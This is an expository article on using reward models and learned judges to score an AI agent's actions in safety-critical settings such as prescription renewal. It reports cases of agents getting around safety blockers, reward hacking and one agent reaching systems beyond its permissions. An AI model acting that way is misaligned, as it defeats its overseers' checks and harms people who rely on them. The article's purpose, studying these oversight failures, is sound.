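# Using reward models to judge whether an AI agent's action is appropriate in safety-critical settings

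## Agents, reward models and the proposal to score each action

An AI agent is a system that works towards a goal by choosing actions, such as querying a database, sending a message or running a program, and reading the results. A reward model is a model trained to score another model's outputs. Developers use reward models during training to make good outputs more frequent, and after training to pick the best of several outputs. They could also use one to check an agent's actions in settings where a wrong action could injure somebody or empty a bank account. They would give the reward model everything the agent has seen and done so far, along with the action the agent is about to take, and treat the score as a judgement on whether that action is appropriate. How far such a score should be trusted and whether it can explain the action are open questions.

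### The agent's loop

Most current agents consist of a large language model with access to tools. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (Ke, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) describes a single agent by its input, called perception, and its output, called action. A person makes a request, and the model writes an action, usually a tool call. The tool runs and returns a result, called the observation. The model reads the observation and writes the next action, and the loop continues until the model finishes or somebody stops it.

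Later sections also use the following invented example. A doctor asks a hospital's agent to renew a patient's prescription. The agent opens the record, finds the drug and its usual dose, and fetches the latest laboratory results. A kidney test from two days earlier shows that the patient now clears the drug more slowly, so the usual dose is too high. The agent can renew at the usual dose, renew at a lower dose without asking anyone, or ask the doctor.

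Everything available before the agent takes one of these actions is the history: the doctor's request, the hospital's rules, the agent's earlier actions and their results. If $x$ stands for the request and the rules in force, $a_i$ for the agent's $i$-th action and $o_i$ for the observation that follows it, the history before step $t$ is

$$h_t = (x, a_1, o_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1}).$$

The full sequence of actions and observations, from the request to the end of the task, is the trajectory.

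*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the same loop as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of step-by-step choice, and uses the history in place of the state of the world. This is convenient, but the history contains only what reached the agent, while the state in a Markov decision process contains everything that affects what happens next. If the patient has started taking a second drug and nobody recorded it, no score computed from the history can reflect it.

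### What a reward model is

The reward models discussed here are usually language models adapted to produce a score. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) further trained GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading language model, to read solutions to mathematics problems and predict whether they were correct. The model outputs its prediction as a single token (a unit of text), and the probability it assigns to the token for "correct" can serve as the score.

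An outcome reward model (ORM) scores an attempt by how it ends. Its training labels record only whether whole attempts succeeded. A process reward model (PRM) scores each step separately. Its labels may come from people who judged the steps or from how the attempts ended.

A language model can also act as a judge without any such training. Kwok and colleagues prompt a general-purpose model to grade an agent's trajectory on a twenty-point scale. They average all the possible grades, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each, instead of using the single grade it writes down. If the model assigns 60% to 14 and 40% to 15, for example, the score is 14.4. These finer scores can separate trajectories that would otherwise tie. On Terminal-Bench, a collection of tasks for agents that work at a computer's command line, judges that wrote down a single grade gave ties in 27% of comparisons.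 With the finer scores, the judge ranked a successful trajectory above a failed one 77.5% of the time, against 73.1% at the coarsest setting. Random guessing would give 50%, so the scores are useful, but they are well short of the accuracy one would want from the only check on a prescription.

"Learned judge" is a convenient collective name for ORMs, PRMs, prompted language models, and guard models (which allow or block an action before it runs).

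### The proposal, and five uses for a score

Written as a function, the proposal is short:

$$s_t = R(h_t, a_t)$$

The judge $R$ takes the history and a candidate action and returns a numerical score. In the hospital, it would score each of the three options. Much of the difficulty comes from the history, because renewing at the usual dose was presumably right for this patient a few months ago. A judge that has learned what a normal renewal looks like will score it highly again. A useful judge has to lower that score because of one line in one laboratory report, which may be far back in the history.

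The formula leaves open what the number measures, and people want it for quite different purposes:

- Choosing among candidates. The agent samples several possible actions and carries out the one with the highest score, a procedure known as best-of-N. Only the order of the scores matters. If all the candidates are bad, the procedure still returns one of them.
- Training the agent. The score serves as the reward in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error in which actions that earn a high reward become more frequent. Kwok and colleagues tried this with simulated robot tasks and report that learning took roughly 1.8 times fewer samples than with a reward for success alone.
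- Blocking an action. The system compares the score with a threshold and refuses to run anything below it. Now the number itself has to mean something, since there may be only one candidate and nothing to rank it against.
- Auditing a finished run. A reviewer goes through the trajectory with a score beside each step and starts with the lowest. This comes too late to prevent harm in that run, but the judge can take its time and can use what happened afterwards.
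- Explaining an action. Somebody asks why the agent lowered the dose and receives the score, or the reasons that the judge wrote down. This is the most doubtful of the uses, because the judge is typically a different model from the one that chose the action.

A judge can be good enough for one of these purposes and useless for another. If it ranked the three renewal options correctly but scored them all far too high, it would serve the first purpose, but all three would pass a threshold.

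### What makes a setting safety-critical

A setting is safety-critical when a wrong action can cause severe harm, which is often irreversible. Most research on reward models assumes that a failed task can be tried again. If a reward model picks a wrong solution to a mathematics problem, for example, somebody can make another attempt, but a patient cannot undo a week of taking the wrong dose.

Severe harm also tends to be rare, at least in any system that people would consider running, so developers have few examples for training or testing the judge. If one in ten thousand renewals at a hospital is dangerous, a judge that approved every renewal would be right 99.99% of the time.

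*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) calls an action catastrophic if the human overseer finds it unacceptable under any circumstances, even on the first day of training. For a learner driver, for example, driving slowly is tolerable but hitting a pedestrian is not. The paper does not try to define catastrophic actions formally, so the overseer has to decide which actions count, and a judge trained on those decisions learns the overseer's mistakes too.

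### Approval-directed agents and the learned blocker

The idea of judging single actions predates language-model agents. In 2014 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano described approval-directed agents. In his example, a machine, Arthur, estimates how a human, Hugh, would rate each available action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate. A goal-directed agent instead picks whatever action it expects to bring about a desired outcome. Christiano hoped that approval would be easier to specify than a goal and that mistakes in it would do less damage, because if Hugh rated carelessly, Arthur would behave carelessly and somebody would notice. The approach limits performance, however. Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both of them, so an excellent action whose merits Hugh cannot see gets a low rating.

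Arthur's estimate of Hugh's rating is, in effect, the function $R(h_t, a_t)$. Christiano also saw that the choice of rating scale matters a great deal when rare disasters are possible. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing under it, while Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to everything else, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and the detour 0.01, so Arthur drives onto the bridge, however bad a collapse would be. If Hugh instead rates the detour 0.995 when the bridge is sound, because it adds only a few minutes, the detour's expected rating rises above 0.99 and Arthur takes it. Labelling actions only as "right" or "wrong" can therefore steer an agent towards a small chance of disaster, even when every label is correct.

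Christiano considered several ways of building Arthur. The one closest to a modern reward model learns Hugh's approval from labelled examples, and Christiano wrote that he would not want to use it where the stakes were high.

Three years later, Saunders and colleagues built and tested a system of this kind. Their agents learned to play Atari video games by reinforcement learning, and the researchers defined certain events in each game as catastrophes. For about four and a half hours, a person watched the game at reduced speed and replaced every catastrophic move with a safe one before it took effect. The researchers used each situation, the proposed move and the person's decision to train an image-recognition network, the Blocker, which then took over from the person. They set its threshold so that it would let almost no catastrophes through, although this meant it would also stop some harmless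 moves.

In Pong and Space Invaders, where the catastrophes were simple, none occurred. In Road Runner, where the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level, the rate fell fiftyfold, from 0.005 deaths per frame to 0.0001, but not to zero. An earlier version of the Road Runner Blocker had failed. The agent could score more points by dying at the right moment and replaying the first level than by moving on to the second. The Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another at the very top of the screen, where the Blocker did not recognise the danger. The death rate climbed almost to that of an agent with no oversight. The failure was partly due to mistaken labels, which the agent's search had exposed. The researchers spent twenty minutes correcting them and retrained the network, which cut the death rate by a factor of twenty.

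The experiment also compared blocking catastrophic actions with only penalizing them. Agents that were heavily penalized for catastrophes but not blocked never entirely stopped causing them. In Pong, this was because an agent that had avoided the forbidden zone for long enough forgot what it had learned and had to relearn it by entering the zone. This is a reason to keep a judge in place while the agent works, even if the same judge has already helped train it.

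Then there is the cost of the labels. Saunders and colleagues estimate the overseer's time as

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}},$$

where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time a person needs for one observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations for each catastrophic one, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophes that the Blocker has to learn from. In Pong the figures were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which comes to a little over four hours. But $\rho$ was low only because the untrained agent blundered constantly. Once it had learned to avoid the zone, $\rho$ rose to about 100,000, and at that rate the same 120 examples would have cost 110 days. An agent built on a capable language model is competent from the start, so its developers face the second figure. If one renewal in ten thousand is dangerous and a pharmacist needs a minute for each, 120 natural examples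 would take 20,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work. Saunders and colleagues suggest seeking catastrophes out deliberately instead of waiting for them, which lowers $\rho$ but raises the question of whether the staged cases resemble the real ones.

Two features of the games made the Blocker's task easier than the hospital's. A last-moment change of course could avert every catastrophe, so the Blocker never had to trace a disaster back to a decision hundreds of frames earlier. It also judged from the current screen and the proposed move, which gave it nearly all the information it needed. In the hospital, judging the action also requires the kidney test, which is not on the current screen.

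In robotics, *UniIntervene++* (2026) extends this idea by having a learned agent decide when to interrupt a robot, what corrective action to take and when to hand control back. The agent keeps learning alongside the robot's own controller, and a human can still take over if needed.

### Agents outside their permissions in 2026

For most of this history the catastrophes were simulated, but by 2026 agents were working on live systems for long stretches and with broad permissions. In September, according to Mint's *From OpenAI to Meta Muse, AI agents are making decisions without humans*, OpenAI disclosed that one of its internal models had reached non-public parts of an Australian government service after being asked to research public statistics. OpenAI said the model had trouble finding the information and then took actions it had no permission to take. The company reported no evidence that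 the model had accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials. The request was harmless, and checking only the final answer would be a poor safeguard, since a correct statistic looks the same whichever page it came from. The fault lay in particular steps the model took after earlier ones had failed, and someone would have had to check those steps against the model's permissions to catch it.

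There are other cases like this one. Mint reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had collected 44 incidents by May 2026 in which agents clearly acted against their users' intent. The count doesn't show how often this happens, because nobody knows how many runs had no such incident.

Testing before release can also miss failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access and, among other measures, added monitoring of whole trajectories before restoring access to a limited group. Banking and industry sources quoted in Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026) describe banks tightening controls on their own agents. A person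 could approve every action, but that would remove much of the benefit of using an agent, so a judge that works at the agent's speed is attractive.

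## What "appropriate given the history" can mean

A judge needs a definite question, and "is this action appropriate?" can mean at least six different ones. They often have the same answer, which makes them easy to confuse, but their answers differ in the prescription example.

### Six properties

The most familiar property is the chance of success. Let $q(h_t, a_t)$ be the probability that the task ends well if the agent takes action $a_t$ after history $h_t$ and then carries on in its usual way. Reinforcement learning calls this the value of the action. Developers can estimate it without anyone judging the step, by letting the agent continue many times from the same point and counting the successes. The value depends on the agent as much as the action, since a clumsy agent can fail even after a good action. It also depends on the definition of success. In the hospital example, success means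 that the patient has a prescription at a suitable dose by the end of the day. If the software instead logged a success whenever a renewal went through, renewing the usual dose would get a high value even if that dose were unsuitable.

A correct step is one that contains no error, given what the history shows and the standards of the field. The outcome doesn't show whether a step was correct, because an attempt can fail after correct steps and a mistake can turn out well by luck. The label has to come from someone who reads the history and knows the subject, who could be a pharmacist here. In mathematics, the labellers of PRM800K, the dataset that Lightman and colleagues released, looked for steps that were "correct and reasonable".

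An action brings the task nearer if it raises the chance of success. If $v(h_t)$ is the average of $q$ over the actions the agent might have taken at that point, the progress is

$$q(h_t, a_t) - v(h_t),$$

which is known as the advantage. The labels come from the same counting of continuations. After any one history, the subtraction takes the same amount off every option, so progress and chance of success always rank the options alike. They differ when somebody compares steps from different points in a run. Rereading the record just before a renewal that is 95% certain to go well has a high chance of success and makes no progress. A clever recovery that lifts the chance from 10% to 40% makes a great deal of progress and will probably still fail.

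The risk of harm is acceptable if the probability of serious harm does not exceed a limit, $P(\text{harm} \mid h_t, a_t) \le \ell$. This needs labels for both the probability and the limit, and they come from different sources. Incident records and pharmacology can help estimate the probability. Whoever is accountable for the harm, such as the hospital, a regulator or the patient, has to decide the limit $\ell$.

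An action is authorised, whatever its consequences, if somebody with the power to allow it has allowed this action for this purpose and has not withdrawn the permission. The label can often come from an access list or a signed order. But permission for one action doesn't extend to similar ones. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026), which deals with agents that disclose data through tool calls, gives the example of a postal address, which may be appropriate to disclose when arranging a delivery but not in a product-support request.

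Finally, an action fits the norms of the setting if the people there, knowing everyone's role, would approve of it or at least not object. They are the ones who can label it, although they may struggle to state the rule they are applying.

The table below assumes that the hospital lets the agent renew prescriptions unchanged, that only doctors may change a dose, and that the doctor has not yet seen the kidney test.

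| Property | Renew at the usual dose | Renew at a lower dose without asking | Ask the doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely to succeed | No, the dose is too high | Yes | Yes, if the doctor answers today |
| Correct step | No, it ignores the kidney test | Yes, medically | Yes |
| Brings the task nearer | No | Yes | Yes, if the doctor answers today |
| Acceptable risk of harm | No | Probably, though the new dose could be too low | Yes, if the answer comes before the next dose |
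| Authorised | Yes, the doctor asked for it | No, only a doctor may change a dose | Yes |
| Fits the norms | No, staff expect a look at recent results | No, staff expect the doctor to decide | Yes, in a private message |

The lower dose is medically right but unauthorised. A judge trained on outcomes would approve it, as would one trained on a pharmacist's view of the dose. A judge that only checked permissions would block it and approve the usual dose. Each judge could be very accurate at the task it had learned. Even the authorisation for the usual dose is debatable, because the doctor gave the instruction without knowing about the test, and a permissions log would not show that.

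Asking passes every row only because the conditions in its column hold. If the next dose is due tonight and nobody can reach the doctor until tomorrow, none of the three options passes every row, and the right response may change as the harm gets closer.

### The same action after a different history

Suppose the kidney test had come back normal. The pharmacy system's final message would be the same, asking the agent to confirm a renewal at the usual dose, but confirming is right only if the test was normal. A rule that uses only the latest message and the proposed action gets identical inputs in both cases, so it must give the same verdict and will be wrong in one of them. On a set of such pairs, it gets exactly half the verdicts right.

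Pairs like this make a good test of a judge. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SameFact*, built 300 of them. Each pair keeps the task, the earlier observations and the proposed action fixed and changes a single fact, which makes the action safe in one version and unsafe in the other. In one pair, for example, the policy on an upload switches from permitting the transfer to prohibiting it. The changed fact concerns authorisation in a quarter of the pairs, an explicit rule in another quarter, the effect of the action in a third group of the same size, and the agreed scope or consent in the rest. The researchers asked six language models whether to allow or block the action and measured

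$$\Delta = P(\text{block} \mid \text{unsafe}) - P(\text{block} \mid \text{safe}).$$

A judge that ignored the fact would score 0 percentage points, and a perfect one would score 100. The six models scored between 53 and 73. They did best when the fact was an explicit rule (84 to 95), worse when it concerned authorisation (38 to 69), and worst when it concerned scope or consent (31 to 47). DeepSeek-V4-Flash almost never blocked a safe action but let through nearly half of the unsafe ones. Most of the six were small or fast models, so stronger ones may do better.

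The experiment also had the same six models choose the next action themselves, and the changed fact made less difference to all of them than when they were judging. When asked for a verdict, GLM-4.7-Flash voted to block 59% of the unsafe actions, but when free to choose, it took the unsafe action 98% of the time. Presenting the choice as a checkpoint raised the models' sensitivity by 8 to 29 points. This is a fairly strong reason to ask a judge explicitly whether an action is appropriate, even if the judge and the agent are the same model.

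Some of the shortfall may come from flaws in the pairs. Two people checked 120 of them, and both accepted 105 on every criterion. They disagreed most about whether the "unsafe" version contained a violation. The pairs also hold the earlier observations fixed, so they test whether a judge uses a nearby fact, but not whether it would find the same fact two hundred steps back.

### Norms, roles and the flow of information

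Fitting the norms is the hardest of the six properties to define. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets et al., 2024) defines norms by how people react. A behaviour is normative if a community has a general, conventional pattern of encouraging it or discouraging the alternative. Explicit norms, such as laws, are ones people can state as rules. Implicit norms, such as how close to stand to a stranger, have no standard wording, but people still agree on when somebody has broken one.

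On this account, the verdict depends on the situation, the roles of the people involved and their culture. Some words are appropriate in a comedy-writing app but not in a tech-support app, even when the same language model runs both. Leibo and colleagues conclude that a single standard of appropriateness for all AI systems would be counterproductive. They also note that a chatbot usually lacks information about who is talking to it and why. A judge lacks this information too, unless the history records who made the request and in what capacity.

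They borrow a decision procedure from the political scientists James March and Johan Olsen, in which a person asks what kind of situation this is, what kind of person they are, and what a person like that does in a situation like this. The hospital's agent might answer that this is a renewal with an abnormal test result, that it is an assistant with no right to prescribe, and that such an assistant asks. The procedure doesn't require the agent to estimate what will happen to the patient.

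Judging appropriateness by a group's norms has a weakness as a safety check, because the norms themselves can be bad. Leibo and colleagues stress that appropriate does not mean morally good, and they note that societies once considered slavery appropriate. If everyone on a busy hospital ward has stopped looking at laboratory results before renewing a prescription, an agent that does the same is acting appropriately by this standard. Norms can also change quickly, so a judge trained on last year's labels may enforce a norm that people have since dropped.

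The theory of contextual integrity gives a more exact account of one class of actions, passing on personal information. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) argued that protecting privacy means keeping to the norms of the context in which people share information. *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* (Nissenbaum, 2019) describes each flow of information by its subject, sender, recipient and type, and by the conditions under which it passes (the transmission principle). Changing one of these five parameters can change whether the flow is appropriate. The agent can appropriately send the kidney result to the treating doctor, but asking the doctor about it in a channel that the whole ward reads changes the recipients, which is why the last cell of the table specifies a private message.

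The theory also helps separate a task's need for information from a person's right to receive it. In *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity*, Ebead, Formanek and Leibo (2026) give the example of a student on an online course who is owed a refund. The billing office needs the student's bank details to pay it. The student should share them if the staff member handling the refund asks, but should refuse a fellow student who asks, even though the refund still requires them.

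Ebead and colleagues simulated conversations of this kind between pairs of language models, one holding private information and the other trying to get it. In the baseline runs, the holders never disclosed anything when there was no need and the asker had no relevant role, and they always disclosed when the need was real and the asker was entitled to the information. They made most of their mistakes when the need was real but the asker was not entitled. In one conversation, a scammer posing as an immigration officer told a woman that she could verify his identity only through a secure portal, which required her social security number, and she eventually gave it to him. Because the characters were simulated, this is evidence about models, not people, but it suggests that a learned judge might mistake an action the task needs for one that somebody has permitted. Refusing everything would not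 solve the problem, because a holder that never shared would be right in three of the four types of case but would wrongly refuse entitled askers with a real need.

*Privacy Conductor* (2026) describes two sources of labels in this field. Some researchers derive norms from legislation and write them in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. Others use surveys that vary the details of a short story and ask people whether the disclosure in it was appropriate. Surveys can capture norms that no law contains, but respondents may disagree. *Say Something Else* (2026) cites research in which people often disagreed about what counts as a privacy violation.

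### Which actions need judging at all

An agent may take hundreds of actions in a run, most of them harmless. To spare a human overseer from approving each one, *The Concept of Action Criticality in AI Safety* (Spielberg and Azaria, 2021) proposes that the agent ask for approval only when an action's criticality exceeds a threshold. Criticality is defined as the action's potential for harm, on a scale from 0 to 1.

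To set the threshold, several people say for each action in a sample whether they would want the agent to ask first, and the majority decides. The threshold $\tau$ is then the highest value that still catches, say, 95% of the actions for which people wanted to be asked:

$$\tau = \max\{c : P(\text{criticality} > c \mid \text{permission required}) \ge 0.95\}.$$

About one in twenty of those actions will go ahead unquestioned. In a hospital, someone would have to check which ones, because that 5% of actions could cause more than 5% of the harm.

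The definition deliberately concerns potential harm. Adding detergent to the laundry may score as high as adding it to a salad, because detergent is dangerous and a crude model can recognise the word. Spielberg and Azaria accept these false alarms because the model then needs much less intelligence than a full judge. However, their model would fail the matched-pair test. It receives only the text of the command, so renewing at the usual dose would have the same criticality before and after the kidney test. This does no harm if every prescription scores high enough to reach a fuller judge. But the model could miss commands that sound harmless and are dangerous only because of the circumstances, such as their example of putting a baby on the balcony, which is fine unless it is freezing outside. The paper proposes the idea without building a model, so it reports no error rates.

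The proposal separately scores dangerous verbs, dangerous objects and things the owner particularly values, then combines the scores by taking either their maximum or a weighted sum. Anyone who wants a single score for appropriateness faces the same choice on a larger scale.

### Whether one number can stand for all six

There is a serious argument that it can. Reinforcement learning rests on the reward hypothesis, according to which any goal amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a single numerical reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what has to be true of a goal for this to hold. Applied to appropriateness, the argument runs as follows:

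1. Everything that matters about an action shows up in the histories it may lead to, including who permitted what. Judging actions therefore comes down to preferring some histories, or gambles between histories, to others.
2. Of any two gambles, the people in charge prefer one or are indifferent (completeness).
3. If they prefer A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C (transitivity).
4. A preference for A over B survives when each is mixed with the same chance of some third thing, C (independence).
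5. If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B (continuity).
6. It follows that a function $u$ gives every history a number, and that one gamble is better than another exactly when its expected $u$ is higher.

The last step is a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which lets us score any action by the expected $u$ of taking it. Bowling and colleagues add that the reward for a further step $t$ after history $h$ is $r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h)$, where $h \cdot t$ is the history with that step added. In general, this reward depends on the whole history, and a reward based on the latest step alone requires a fifth axiom. So even if the argument succeeds, it does not justify using a judge that ignores the past or guarantee that a judge with limited memory could compute the reward.

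Continuity fails if permission comes strictly first. Suppose a hospital ranks a permitted cure (A) above a permitted treatment that merely helps (B), and ranks anything unpermitted (C) below both. If it won't accept any chance of C in exchange for a better treatment, every gamble that includes C is worse than B. Without C, the gamble is just A, which is better than B. No gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B, so no $u$ exists. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) makes the general point that a single number cannot represent some strict priorities of this kind.

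Limits on risk cause a similar problem for independence. Suppose the hospital picks the faster treatment unless its risk of severe harm exceeds 1%. Treatment A is faster but carries a 2% risk, while B is slower and carries none, so the hospital picks B. Now suppose a coin flip determines whether the patient gets the treatment or goes home safely without it. The overall risk of A falls to 1%, so the hospital switches to A, even though the coin flip added the same chance of going home safely to both options.

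*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) instead questions completeness, the assumption that a person either prefers one of two options or likes them equally. People may have no common scale for values such as happiness and justice, so they may have no preference between two options even though they don't like them equally.

On the mathematics, defenders of the single number can reasonably reply that these preferences are at fault. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) leaves open whether objectives that break the axioms are reasonable. The coin example looks like a mistake on reflection, because once the coin has come up for treatment the patient faces the full 2%. A hospital that really put permission above everything would forbid an unpermitted action even if it was certain to save a life. Most people who say "never" probably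 mean a very large penalty, which a single number can express.

The harder objection is that the theorem only guarantees that a suitable number exists, and somebody still has to choose it. Suppose a judge scores each option for medical suitability $m$ and permission $p$, and combines them as

$$s = w\,m + (1 - w)\,p.$$

Suppose the usual dose has $m = 0.1$ and $p = 1$, the lower dose has $m = 0.9$ and $p = 0$, and asking the doctor has $m = 0.8$ and $p = 1$, losing 0.2 on $m$ for the delay. Asking scores highest as long as $w$ is below about 0.91. Above that, the lower dose scores highest, and the agent changes the dose without asking the doctor. If nobody can reach the doctor, only the two renewals remain, and the lower dose scores higher once $w$ exceeds about 0.56. No laboratory result can show whether $w$ should be 0.5 or 0.95, because $w$ determines how far the hospital will let software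 override its division of labour.

Competent people will also disagree about what is appropriate. Nissenbaum observes that some people think physicians should respect whatever path a patient chooses, while others think physicians have a duty to steer. Two good doctors could therefore label the same action differently without either making a mistake. If half the labellers give an action 1 and half give it 0, the average is 0.5, which is also what the judge would learn if everyone had been unsure. Leibo and colleagues suggest treating labellers as jurors, who apply the rules they are given and set aside their own preferences. That should make the labels more consistent, but whoever writes the rules then decides what counts as appropriate.

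Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues revised their theory in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026), which tries to explain human norms without assuming any underlying reward and treats weighing consequences as itself a practice that some communities expect in some situations. If the revised theory is right, the preferences in premise 1 come partly from the norms that the score is supposed to capture. A score could still approximate people's verdicts in a familiar setting, but it would be less likely to carry over to another one.

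### Separate scores and written rules

The natural reply is to have the judge score each of the six properties separately. The system could then stop any action that scored below the minimum for any one of them. A reviewer would see that the lower dose failed on permission and the usual dose failed on safety, which a single score would not show. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) cites a proof that multidimensional rewards can express strictly more goals than single-number rewards, although multidimensional rewards still cannot express every goal.

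Six separate scores need six sets of labels from different people, and their false alarms add up. If each check wrongly stops 2% of appropriate actions, and the errors are independent, the six together stop $1 - 0.98^6$, or about 11%. Separate scores also don't remove the trade-off. When the doctor is unreachable and every option fails at least one check, somebody still has to decide which failure is worst, which amounts to choosing $w$ again.

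Written rules suit some of the properties better than others. A list of who may change a dose settles authorisation without a learned judge, and people can inspect and correct it. Norms lose more when they are turned into rules. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) argues that developers often reduce contextual integrity to legal compliance or to guarding a fixed set of sensitive details, which leaves out the roles and purposes central to the theory. Implicit norms are, by definition, hard to write down. The hospital can write a rule that only doctors change doses, but will find it much harder to write one for when a test result justifies waking the doctor at night.

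## Outcome scores: how likely the attempt is to end well after this action

The easiest label to collect for a finished attempt records whether it ended well. A program can assign this label without anyone reading the steps, by comparing the final answer with the correct one or checking later whether the patient has the prescription. An outcome reward model (ORM) trained on enough of these labels can also score an unfinished attempt, so it could be used to judge single actions.

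### From finished attempts to a score for one action

To train an ORM, developers let a model attempt many tasks, often dozens of times each, and record which attempts succeeded. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained a language model to read a solution and predict "correct" or "incorrect" after every step. Every step is labelled according to the final answer, so a step that contains a mistake is still labelled "correct" if the final answer was right.

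This seems a crude way to label steps, but it averages out into something useful. Suppose the training data include 40 attempts in which the agent took the same action after the same history, and 36 of them ended well. The inputs are identical, so the model has to give all 40 the same score $f$, and its squared error is

$$36(f-1)^2 + 4f^2.$$

This is smallest at $f = 36/40 = 0.9$, the share of attempts that ended well. Yu, Gao and Wang (2023) prove in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* that, in general, a model that minimizes squared error on outcome labels gives each partial solution the probability that it will end in a correct answer. For an agent, this probability is the value $q(h_t, a_t)$.

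The proof applies to partial solutions that appear in the training data, and it assumes the model is flexible enough to fit the average outcome for each. In practice, a judge nearly always scores a history that was not in its training data, so its score depends on how well it generalizes from similar histories.

Forecasting whether an attempt will succeed differs from judging whether a step is correct. Yu and colleagues tested their model on the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to reach 24. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, the step 13 × 10 = 130 is correct arithmetic, but no combination of 4, 9 and 130 makes 24. The step 13 − 9 = 4 leaves 4, 4 and 10, which can make 24. Someone checking the arithmetic would pass both steps, but a good forecast would score the second higher. A small language model solved 78.7% of the puzzles when it chose its steps by the forecast, with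 20 candidates at each step, compared with 11% when it wrote the most likely continuation.

Lu, Dou and colleagues (2024), in *AutoPSV*, state the same result as a theorem and use it to locate mistakes. If $f_t$ is the forecast after step $t$, they compute the relative change

$$\Delta_t = \frac{f_{t+1} - f_t}{f_t}$$

and label a step wrong if the forecast falls too far, along with every step after it. In a test on arithmetic slips, a threshold of a 50% fall caught 90% of them, with a precision of 0.85.

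The method did much worse on harder material. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, retrained it on 197,000 examples and tested it on ProcessBench, where a judge has to find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution or say there is none. It scored 45.3 out of 100, while the same underlying language model scored 63.8 when they simply prompted it to look for the error.

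With agents, a falling forecast is also ambiguous, because the forecast changes when the environment returns bad news. If $v(h)$ is again the average value of the actions the agent might take after history $h$, the change from one action to the next splits into two parts:

$$q(h_{t+1}, a_{t+1}) - q(h_t, a_t) = \underbrace{q(h_{t+1}, a_{t+1}) - v(h_{t+1})}_{\text{advantage of the new action}} + \underbrace{v(h_{t+1}) - q(h_t, a_t)}_{\text{news from the environment}}.$$

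When the kidney test comes back abnormal, the chance of a quick renewal falls, even though fetching the test was right. The advantage leaves out this drop because it compares the new action only with the alternatives at the same point.

### Rollouts

Developers can also estimate the value directly by counting successes among sampled continuations, known as rollouts. Math-Shepherd, published in 2024, used rollouts to label the steps of mathematical solutions without human judges.

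According to Fan and colleagues, this family of methods counts a step as good if a correct continuation from it exists. An action that usually fails can meet this standard. If an action leads to success only 10% of the time, the chance that at least one of eight rollouts succeeds is $1 - 0.9^8$, or about 57%. A wrong step can also pass because the model corrects it later. On ProcessBench, a seven-billion-parameter model trained on Math-Shepherd's labels scored 28.9, while the same base model trained on PRM800K's human step labels scored 56.5.

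Rollouts also take a lot of computation. Running eight from each step of a fifty-step trajectory means generating 400 continuations. All eight from a given step have to start from exactly the same situation, which is easy in mathematics, where the situation is just the text so far, but rollouts in a hospital would need a simulator.

### AgentPRM

Choudhury (2025), in *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents*, applied these ideas to agents with a method called AgentPRM. It repeats three stages:

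1. The current agent attempts many tasks, several times each. For every pair of a history and an action, the program collects the set $G(h, a)$ of recorded trajectories that pass through it and averages their results. Leaving aside a discount for later rewards, the label is

$$\hat{q}(h, a) = \frac{1}{|G(h, a)|} \sum_{\tau \in G(h, a)} R(\tau),$$

where $R(\tau)$ is the result of trajectory $\tau$.

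2. A language model learns to predict $\hat{q}$ from the history and the action.

3. The agent trains to choose actions with higher predicted scores. A penalty keeps it close to its previous version, because the reward model has seen only what that version did.

The improved agent then goes back to the first stage. Choudhury tested the method on ALFWorld, a text game with household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet. He used a small agent and a small reward model, each with three billion parameters. On games unlike those in training, the agent's success rate rose from 64.9% to 73.9%, 85.8% and 88.1% over three rounds. With best-of-16 selection at each turn, it reached 91.0%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much stronger general model of the time, reached 76.1% with the same instructions.

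The name "process reward model" may be misleading here, because the model scores every step using only information about how the games ended, and nobody judged the steps themselves. If the definition of success leaves out permission or harm, the step scores do too.

The averaging also depends on the agent reaching the same history repeatedly, which happens in a small text game. In a hospital, no two histories would match word for word, so each set $G(h, a)$ would contain a single trajectory. The label would then be the same as the ORM label, which copies the final result to every step.

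Choudhury also found a clear case of reward hacking. With a reward model trained on 10,000 rollouts, the agent's success rate peaked at 82% and then fell to 70% as training continued past 400 steps, while the average score from the reward model kept rising. Choudhury trained several reward models on different parts of the data to check whether their scores would show the problem, but those scores all rose too. The decline could be detected only by measuring the real success rate, which in a hospital would require following up patients.

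### When step scores preserve the best action

Developers often add up step scores over a run and train the agent to maximize the total. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that when the scores are values, this can produce a bad policy (rule for choosing actions), even if every value is exact. Training the agent to maximize the sum of advantages avoids this problem.

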